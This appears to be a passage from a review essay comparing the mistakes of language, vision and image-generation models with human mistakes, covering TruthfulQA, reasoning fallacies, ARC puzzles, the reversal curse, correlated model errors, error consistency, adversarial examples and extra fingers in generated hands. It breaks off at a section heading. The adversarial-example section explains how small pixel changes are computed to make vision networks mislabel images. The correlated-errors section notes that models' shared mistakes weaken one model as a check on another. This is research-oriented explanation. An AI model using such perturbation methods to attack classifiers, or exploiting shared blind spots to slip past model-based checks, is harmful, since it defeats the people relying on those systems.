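Pupils who read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number also judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, so the error is not new. Models could have learned it from pupils' work, or arrived at it separately from correct text about something else, such as software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. It is not known which happened.

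### Models' wrong answers and pupils' wrong answers

A few studies directly compare models' mistakes with people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examines whether models' wrong answers match the wrong options that students pick in multiple-choice tests. This format limits what a match can prove, because teachers often write the wrong options to reflect common misconceptions, so a model that answers incorrectly will usually make a humanlike mistake. An answer like 815, or a stranger one, can't appear unless someone has included it as an option.

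Researchers can also deliberately train models to reproduce human misconceptions, in which case the errors come from the training data. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how further training gives a model specific student misconceptions, which could be useful for simulating pupils or training tutors.

The causes of the errors differ more clearly than the answers do. Brown and VanLehn argue that many bugs begin when a pupil gets stuck and improvises. A pupil who has not learned to borrow from zero may leave the zero alone and get 35 for 203 − 178 instead of 25. In VanLehn's sample, 64 pupils had this bug, 30 of them along with other bugs. A language model does not get stuck in this way, because it always has a probability for every possible next token. GPT-J's errors also lack the dependence on particular columns that makes children's bugs recognisable,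 although GPT-J was adding and the children were subtracting.

A fairer test would give models and pupils the same subtraction problems, let both write their own answers, and run the same diagnostic program on both sets of answers. If a model borrowed from the tens column in every problem, it would be making an error that VanLehn's teachers never expect from a child.

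## Comparing the reasoning mistakes of people and models

Psychologists have studied faulty reasoning closely, so there is plenty of human evidence to compare models with. Researchers give people and models the same questions, or use human answers from older experiments, and check whether the wrong answers match. Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from web text, which must contain many bad arguments. The comparisons can show whether people make a kind of error, but they seldom show whether a model's training data contained it.

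### Misconceptions that models repeat

A false belief is easier to copy than a faulty inference because people state the belief explicitly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a model's false answers. One is that the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as "14812" (it is 152,643). The other is that the false answer is likely given the training text, and the paper calls such an answer an "imitative falsehood". For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which people often write. An imitative falsehood is an inherited error if the model did learn it from that text.

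To find such questions, they tested their first drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often models err on ordinary questions. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who answered 250 of them with access to the internet. Someone without that access would presumably fall for more of the misconceptions.

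Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, from an open family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's was seven years of bad luck. Useless answers counted as truthful, which favoured the small models. But larger models also did worse on a test that ruled out such answers, in which Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to prepared answers.

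This decline is expected if models inherit errors from their training text, but it could also have come from a quirk in how the questions were worded. To check the wording, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Most of the false answers were probably imitated from the training text, although counting the same falsehoods in that text would be more direct evidence.

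GPT-3 also stated that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. A story in which robots obey these laws contains no mistake, so the model may have made the error itself by taking fiction for fact, instead of learning the error from its training data. Few adults would do that with robots, so this answer is a better candidate for a novel error than the one about knuckles.

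### The decline did not last

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest on the benchmark, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Post-training explains part of the improvement, since base models score well below post-trained models of similar general ability. But larger recent base models also score higher than smaller ones, which the simple argument that models inherit errors from their training data does not predict. These models may have learned from web pages that correct misconceptions, or from the benchmark itself, which has been public since 2021.

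*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models and found that in most families, truthfulness scores fell with size among the smaller models and then levelled off or rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. Families trained on carefully selected text, such as Phi, showed no decline, as one would expect if small models in other families were copying misconceptions from the web. However, these families differ in other ways too, and Pythia, the family Amin studied most, fits the account poorly. Amin puts its turning point at about 3.5 billion parameters, yet across all eight Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion, truthfulness fell almost in lockstep as scores on a test of everyday reasoning rose.

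*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every family of small open models it covers, but that the smallest models did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose a true answer 22.4% of the time, compared with about 26% for guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge would do as well as guessing, so something about the false answers must have made this model more likely to choose them.

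The wording of the prepared answers also affects scores. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. The classifier distinguished true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. True answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something, so a model that merely favoured denials would look truthful. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest cues, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs.

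Models may also repeat misconceptions more often than people do. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares the answers of models and people to 28 statements about autism. Models were wrong 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%. GPT-4, the best of the models, was wrong 41.6% of the time. People did much better than models on myths such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, perhaps because about a fifth of them had a close relationship with an autistic person. The result fits the earlier argument that a model can make a common mistake more frequent by favouring the most likely answer. However, GPT-4 is old, and newer models may do better.

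### Fallacies that a theory predicts

A fallacy is harder to trace to a source than a misconception, because it can turn up in an argument about anything. The erotetic theory, which treats reasoning as answering questions, is precise enough for a computer program to work out which fallacies people will commit. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, explain it with this problem:

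- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In experiments, about 60% of people said yes. According to the theory, they reason as follows:

1. The first statement raises a question with two possible answers, "Mary's ace and someone's king" and "John's queen and someone's jack".
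2. Sally's king matches the answer about Mary, so they drop the answer about John.
3. The answer that remains includes Mary's ace.

The mistake is to ignore John's case. Suppose that John has a queen, Bill has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. Both statements are true, but the conclusion is false. People who ask whether Sally could also have a king in John's case will keep both possibilities and see that the statements don't settle whether Mary has an ace.

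In the tests by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, predicted fallacies rose from 18% of answers for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4, while correct answers also rose, from 56% to 64%. The predicted fallacies therefore made up about 40% of GPT-3's wrong answers and over 90% of GPT-4's. The problems included famous puzzles, such as one in which people rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The models could have read about these puzzles in training, so Koralus and Wang-Maścianica changed the wording of some problems.

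The theory predicts that asking more questions prevents fallacies. For GPT-3.5, an instruction to turn every premise into a question prevented 14 of 17 fallacies, while an instruction to reason step by step prevented only 4. For GPT-4, the question instruction prevented 7 of 19 and the step-by-step instruction prevented 8, so the question instruction had no advantage.

Richardson and colleagues avoided famous puzzles by generating 383 new ones. Their program made random changes to standard arguments and kept a problem only if the theory predicted a fallacy. It then gave each problem an unfamiliar setting, such as an alchemist's laboratory where "cosmic dust is transmuting". The prompt asked what, if anything, followed, and mentioned that the answer might be nothing. For each of 38 models, Richardson and colleagues calculated

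fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers

The share of mistakes that looked human rose with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was moderate (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). Among the 19 models with an estimate of training computation, the share also rose with computation (ρ = 0.489). The share of correct answers averaged 41% and did not rise with the rating, so higher-rated models made about as many mistakes as lower-rated ones. Fallacies did not rise detectably as a share of all problems, so the trend appears only when they are measured as a share of mistakes.

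The effect of premise order is stronger evidence. The order makes no logical difference, but people fall for the fallacy less often when they hear about Sally's king first, because there is not yet a question for that premise to answer. Reversing the premises turned 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers, and 46% of those made by the newest GPT-4o model in the test. The effect was statistically significant in most of the models. A model could reach the wrong conclusion about Mary in several ways, not all of which would depend on the order of the premises.

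Nobody gave the 383 problems to human participants, so the experiment used the theory's predictions in place of human answers. The wrong answers that the theory did not predict could be careless slips, human fallacies that it overlooks, or errors that no person would make. Any new kind of error would be among these unpredicted answers, so the fallacy rate would not reveal it. Richardson and colleagues take no position on why the rate rises, but suggest that stronger models may have trained on more faulty human reasoning, or that post-training may make models reason more alike.

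### When beliefs interfere with logic

Familiar subject matter also affects how well people reason, which is one reason to use invented substances. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether an argument is valid, and the Wason selection task.

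In one version of the Wason task, four cards show E, C, 4 and 5. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "If a card has an E on one side, it has a 4 on the other." Most don't turn over the 5, although an E on its other side would break the rule. On all three tasks, people and models answered more accurately when the content supported the correct logic.

A model could learn to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions even if its training text contained no bad arguments. "Roses are flowers" is much more likely to appear in accurate text than "roses are not flowers", so a good predictor may favour it even after an invalid argument. But the web also contains many bad arguments for things people already believe, and a model could learn the tendency from those. Both routes lead to the same answers, so even a close match between a model's answers and people's can't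 show whether the model learned the error from people's bad arguments or developed it independently. Finding out would require training a model only on valid arguments, as Ye and colleagues did with arithmetic solutions, and then testing it on invalid ones.

### Puzzle errors rewritten as programs

For *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), Solim LeGris and colleagues collected wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), then searched for the rule behind each mistake. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because solvers fill in the answer cell by cell, they can make mistakes that no author of multiple-choice options thought of.

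The human answers came from an existing dataset with more than 1,700 participants. LeGris and colleagues removed probable slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells, which left 6,261 distinct wrong answers. For each one, they gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle correctly and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong grid. They ran every edited program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing a cell or two of difference in larger grids. A program that passed this check could still be a bad explanation of the mistake.

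In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues call this "attribute misselection": using the right operation with the wrong feature or value. It was the most common of their seven categories of error in people and in both models. One model was tested at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the result was the same at each.

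| | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers that an edited program reproduced | Attribute misselection, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 43% |

*The figures come from the 400 puzzles in ARC's training set, except that the models' shares in the last column cover only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made at least one error. The human errors include second and third attempts, so small differences between people and models mean little.*

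People and models also oversimplified. The programs behind their errors were shorter than the correct ones, even after LeGris and colleagues allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. The extra shortening was about 14 percentage points for people. For the models, on the 56 shared puzzles, it ranged from 12 points for Qwen3.5-27B to 29 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, and the less accurate settings simplified more. About a fifth of the human errors that the method reproduced followed a rule that fitted only some of the puzzle's examples.

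When people wrote such rules, the rules fitted the first examples on the screen more often than the last, as if people had settled on a rule before checking the rest. Of the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same pattern. The pattern in people may instead arise because puzzle designers tend to put simpler examples first.

LeGris and colleagues then trained three types of classifier to tell human errors from model errors based on which operations were added or removed in the edited programs. Each score below is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen model error as more model-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5.

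| Errors compared with people's | Range over the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Both models pooled | 0.65–0.69 |
| Settings less accurate than people | 0.68–0.77 |
| Settings more accurate than people | 0.57–0.63, not reliably above chance |

The classifiers relied on many weak clues. For example, extra arithmetic appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. The low scores for the more accurate models do not prove that their errors are indistinguishable from people's, because the classifiers had fewer of these models' errors to learn from and were given only changes in how often each operation appeared.

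The method also favours finding similarities between the mistakes of people and models. It explains only about half the errors, and because it starts from the correct program and replaces lines without adding any, it is likely to miss errors that make a rule more complicated. It is also likely to leave out answers that follow no coherent rule. The error categories are uncertain too. When LeGris and colleagues planted errors of known types, the full procedure assigned the right category at most 76% of the time.

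People and models nevertheless tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates on the puzzles had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model setting, while the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. If people and models use the wrong feature on different puzzles, "uses the wrong feature" is too broad a rule to predict where errors will occur. Under that rule, the models' errors are of a kind that people make, but a narrower rule that predicted which puzzles each of them fails might reveal differences.

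### Taking remarks literally

Misunderstandings in conversation give clearer evidence that people and models make different mistakes. "The kitchen is a bit warm" may be a request to open a window, which a listener could mistake for a remark about temperature. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about implied meanings in English and Mandarin Chinese. Many of the wrong options were labelled by type of misunderstanding, so they could compare how people and models went wrong.

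For the human comparison, ten native speakers of each language answered questions based on dialogue from television comedies. The table shows how often wrong answers were literal readings.

| | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a joke's punchline | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Meaning implied by breaking a conversational rule | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

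Models took remarks literally more often than people did in all six comparisons, but the human percentages are rough. The Chinese speakers made only about 20 mistakes on irony, about three of them literal. Cao and colleagues left the human results out of their statistical tests. They also switched off or minimised the reasoning that some models normally do before answering. Even so, Gemini-3.5-Flash outscored the native speakers in five of the six comparisons.

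People also make literal mistakes, so models differ from them only in how often they do. The difference is likely because literal options tend to share words or meaning with the remark, which may lead a model to choose them. Prompting the models to consider what the speaker was thinking lowered the literal share of their errors, while a general prompt to reason step by step raised it slightly. In the short, purpose-written scenarios, the prompt about the speaker's thinking mostly replaced literal errors with other wrong interpretations.

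### Facts that work in one direction

A language model can learn that a person directed a film and still be unable to name the film's director. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), and *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains how they tested it. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, paired the names and descriptions at random so that no web page could contain the answers, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Given only the description, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

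The training sentences contained no wrong names, so the model could not have copied this error from them. People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet, but someone who remembers the sentence about Daphne Barrington can normally say who directed the film. People therefore make the error too if it is defined as finding reverse recall harder. Doing no better than chance in reverse, despite successful forward recall, is a good candidate for a novel error, though these studies did not give people the same sentences to learn.

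The reversal curse seems to come from how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns to predict each token from the ones before it, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text. On one version of the test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Training Llama further with a different method raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

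More text alone does not solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that they appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and certain other phrases intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The experiments, which date from 2023 and 2024, establish that correct text can produce the failure and that changing the training can greatly reduce it. They are too old to show how often current models fail in this way.

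### Mistakes that models share

In the ARC study, models agreed with one another more than with people about which puzzles were hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. In one collection of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that instruction-tuning, a form of post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, strengthens the trend.

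*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. If the models had chosen at random among each question's nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on average. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. When every model chooses the same "wrong" option, the answer key may be wrong, as it often was in the inflection data that Gorman and colleagues checked.

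Models can share mistakes that people don't make. They learn from overlapping web text, including text written by other models, and their developers use similar methods. Any of these could give two models the same error, as could a tempting wrong answer that would also fool people. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to distinguish inherited, convergent and novel errors unless people answer the same questions.

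Models often make the same mistakes, so one model is a poor check on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* also finds that polling many models usually fails to make answers more truthful when the answers are hard to verify. A person who can solve the problem may be a better check than another model, since people and models failed on different ARC puzzles.

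## Mistakes in recognising and generating images

People and models tended to fail on different ARC puzzles, even when their mistakes looked alike. Vision researchers have a standard measure for this comparison, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call *error consistency*. It shows how far two systems fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

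κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an image if both label it correctly or both mislabel it. Suppose each is right on 80% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they instead agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, and both are wrong on 8% of the images, twice the 4% expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they always fail together, and a κ of 0 means they fail together as often as expected by chance.

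The measure ignores which wrong label each system gave. If a person labels a cat "dog" and a model labels it "oven", the measure counts them as agreeing. A high κ therefore doesn't show that two systems make the same kind of error, though a κ near zero is good evidence that they find images hard for different reasons.

### Which images people and models get wrong

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People and networks both do well on ordinary photographs, so most of the tests used altered ones: line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue-conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16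 categories.

| Systems compared on cue-conflict images | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| People and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| People and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| People and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Its developers had presented CORnet-S as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, but its errors matched those of ResNet-50 far better than those of any person. Agreement between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings, but higher on silhouettes, where more accurate networks matched people better. In all three tests the networks were more consistent with one another than people were, much as language models often share wrong answers.

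Cue-conflict images also show what kind of error the networks make. People nearly always go by shape. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that networks tend to go by texture. A network that goes by texture even when shape indicates a different label will make predictable mistakes, such as labelling a cat with elephant skin "elephant". Some ImageNet labels are wrong, but the dataset presumably doesn't contain that mistake. Shape and texture indicate the same label in ordinary photographs, so a network can learn from correct examples to rely on either. I think this is one of the better candidates for a novel error, although a cue-conflict image, like an invented verb, has no strictly correct answer.

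### Better accuracy, different mistakes

In 2021 Geirhos and a larger group published *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which draws on 85,120 trials with 90 people. Newer models handled distorted images nearly as well as people did, but according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the difference in error consistency remained large. Machine Learning for Science, a research blog, reported in 2022 that larger training sets helped much more than learning methods inspired by biology.

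The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on web-scale collections, reports values of κ between people and models from 0.15 to 0.45. Wolff and colleagues report 0.28 on the 2021 study's benchmark for a version of OpenCLIP, a model trained on about two billion captioned web images. The previous record was 0.31, set by Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to label images. Some had taken this as a sign that learning to generate images makes a model see more as people do.

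Wolff and colleagues found that some of the earlier mismatch came from the amount of detail in the images the models received, rather than from how the models interpreted them. Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank OpenCLIP's images in the same way, without retraining the model, its κ rose to 0.35, and with a suitable blur it reached 0.37. They say that this halves the remaining gap, which implies that people agree with one another at about 0.43. The human eye also filters out fine detail, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second.

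Accuracy also limits κ. Suppose people are right on 75% of images and a model is right on 95%, and the model fails only on images that people also get wrong. They agree on 80% of images, against 72.5% expected by chance, so κ is only 0.27. Models are now more accurate than people on some kinds of distorted images, so a low κ does not necessarily mean that they fail on images people get right.

People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.489 between people on silhouettes, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Small tests add random variation. With 160 images, two systems with unrelated errors can easily score anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.15 by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem.

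Models that describe whole scenes still misidentify objects. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) gives the example of a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun. People also misread an unclear object because of what surrounds it, so this mistake looks human, whether or not the model learned it from its training captions.

### Changes that people barely see

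An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a bear that a network labels "truck" after a slight change to its pixels, although it is still obviously a bear to a person.

A program finds such a change by working out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the wrong label more probable. It then shifts every pixel a little in whichever direction does so, and repeats. A limit called ε keeps each pixel within a few steps of its original value on a scale from 0 to 255. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, often mislabel the same altered image.

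Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered image exploits real patterns the network has learned, rather than a random flaw caused by bad learning. Photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that are associated with the correct label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, whether a pair of ears or a barely visible ripple.

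They define this for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A *feature* f is any number that can be computed from an image x, scaled to average zero. It is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of (the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed δ) > 0

Adversarial examples, on this account, come from features that pass the first test but not the second.

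The key experiment works as follows:

1. Take a correctly labelled photograph, for instance of a dog.
2. Alter it very slightly, so that a trained network sees a cat.
3. Change its label to "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should learn nothing useful from it.

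| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small images) | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and get the test photographs wrong. A network can score well only by using the invisible patterns, which do indicate real cats. The random version is slightly less convincing, because a little information from visible features can leak into it.

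In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool. This suggests that the weakness depends on what is in the data and not only on how networks learn.

They acknowledge that their account doesn't cover every case. Another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are, because if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good general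 representations from them alone.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the bear, the network learned the truck-like pattern from its training data, but not the error. In the training photographs, the pattern accompanied trucks and the labels were correct. The network makes the mistake only when someone puts the pattern in an image without a truck. This explanation leaves open whether people ever make the same mistake.

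### Whether people are swayed too

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then built alterations that fooled all ten networks at once. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

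People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The alterations might simply have degraded the pictures, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but destroyed its fit with the picture. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on those with the upright alteration. In the other, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the label targeted by the alteration more often than chance would predict.

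The alterations, at 32 steps out of 255, were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used much smaller changes and removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. The picture itself might show neither a cat nor a truck. Even with changes of only two steps, people tended to pick the same version as the networks.

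The alterations had a real but tiny effect on people, who chose in line with them on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in designing the alterations did so on 85.3%. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single altered picture showed, participants made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

Earlier evidence for a resemblance between human and machine errors is weaker. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an image designed to fool it. But people can guess the label without making the same mistake themselves. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people often seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement between people and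 machines fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison avoids much of this objection because it uses two versions of the same picture that differ only in the alteration.

The classification therefore depends on the rule. The error is convergent if the rule is "leans towards the class that a faint alteration suggests", because both networks and people do this. It is novel under the rule "calls a plainly visible bear a truck because of a faint alteration", which describes only networks. I find the second rule more useful because it describes the error that matters to anybody relying on the label. However, an adversarial attack, like the chess program that searched for illegal replies, finds failures that would rarely happen by accident.

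### How a diffusion model makes an image

Extra fingers are probably the best-known mistake of image generators. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, and clasped hands can look as if they have extra fingers, but photographs that show this are very rare. Researchers can't easily check the billions of web images used to train a generator, so they have trained smaller models on images of five-fingered hands only.

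Most of this work concerns diffusion models, the type behind generators such as Stable Diffusion. During training, a program takes a photograph and adds random noise to it:

noisy image = a × photograph + b × noise

The photograph is almost intact when a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, and it disappears as a approaches 0 and b approaches 1. The network receives the noisy image and has to predict the noise. It becomes good at this after training on many photographs at many noise levels.

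To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the current image, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. The early steps settle the broad layout and the later ones fill in the detail. In effect, the network estimates at each step which way each pixel should move to make the image look more like a training image. This direction is called the *score*.

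*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the fact that this procedure, if followed ideally, would only copy training images. For any finite set of training images, one can calculate the ideal answer at every step, which is to move towards an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have turned into the current noisy image. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image gets more weight, until the process ends with an exact copy of it.

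A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training images, and would never draw a sixth finger unless one of those images showed one. It would be like the language model that makes no errors because it only repeats its training text. Everything new that a diffusion model draws, good or bad, comes from learning the task imperfectly. The two explanations of extra fingers attribute them to different imperfections in that learning.

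### Blending between groups of images

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that diffusion models blend separate groups of training examples, called modes. Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. The 50,000 training numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with almost none in between. The trained model mostly produced numbers from these clusters, but some of its 100 million outputs fell in the gaps.

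Late in the process, the ideal score moves a number slightly below 1.5 down to 1 and a number slightly above it up to 2, so its direction flips abruptly at the midpoint. Such a sudden jump is hard for a neural network to learn, so it learns a gentle slope instead. Near the midpoint the slope gives only a weak push, which is why some numbers get stuck there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's output with the ideal score, the in-between numbers disappeared.

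The model blended clusters less often when it was trained on more data or when the clusters were further apart. When the clusters were arranged in a grid, it blended only nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues next trained a model on pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared half the time, and never more than once in a picture, but about 5% of the pictures the model generated contained the same shape twice. They attribute this to blending inside the network, where pictures with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom.

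A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The photographs were clear and showed whole hands, so these errors can't have come from training images in which hands hold cups or take up a small corner, which is a common explanation for such errors.

The link between the hands and the numbers is mostly an analogy. Aithal and colleagues did not show that a six-fingered hand lies between two groups of five-fingered ones, and their best evidence for a link is indirect. When the model is generating a number that will land in a gap, its prediction of the final result keeps fluctuating in the last steps. Predictions also fluctuated more for faulty hands than for good ones, and a filter based on this removed 80% of the faulty hands while keeping 81% of the good ones.

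### How often the fingers are wrong

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often such mistakes occur. They built three training sets in which every image obeyed a rule about the number of objects, and used separate programs to count the objects in the generated images.

| Training images | Rule that all of them obey | Outputs that break it, 1,000 steps | Outputs that break it, faster methods with 25 to 100 steps |
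|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pictures of white shapes | At least one shape, and none twice | 0.6% | 2.2–3.8% |
| 30,000 rendered pictures of mugs, apples and clocks | At least one object, and no type twice | 5.0% | 7.9–10.0% |
| 5,050 photographs of hands | Five fingers | 10.8% | 13.0–16.0% |

The figures for hands exclude images in which the fingers were too blurred or deformed to count. Fu and colleagues' hand model had earlier been trained to generate celebrity portraits. Hands in those portraits could have had some influence, but it is hard to see how they would have caused the model to add fingers.

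Generated hands can also look better while more often having the wrong number of fingers. With one of the faster methods, increasing the number of steps from 25 to 100 cut the share of blurred or deformed hands from 18.1% to 10.6% but raised the share with the wrong number of fingers from 13.0% to 14.6%. Consistent with this, a standard score for image quality predicted counting errors poorly.

### Correct patches without a count
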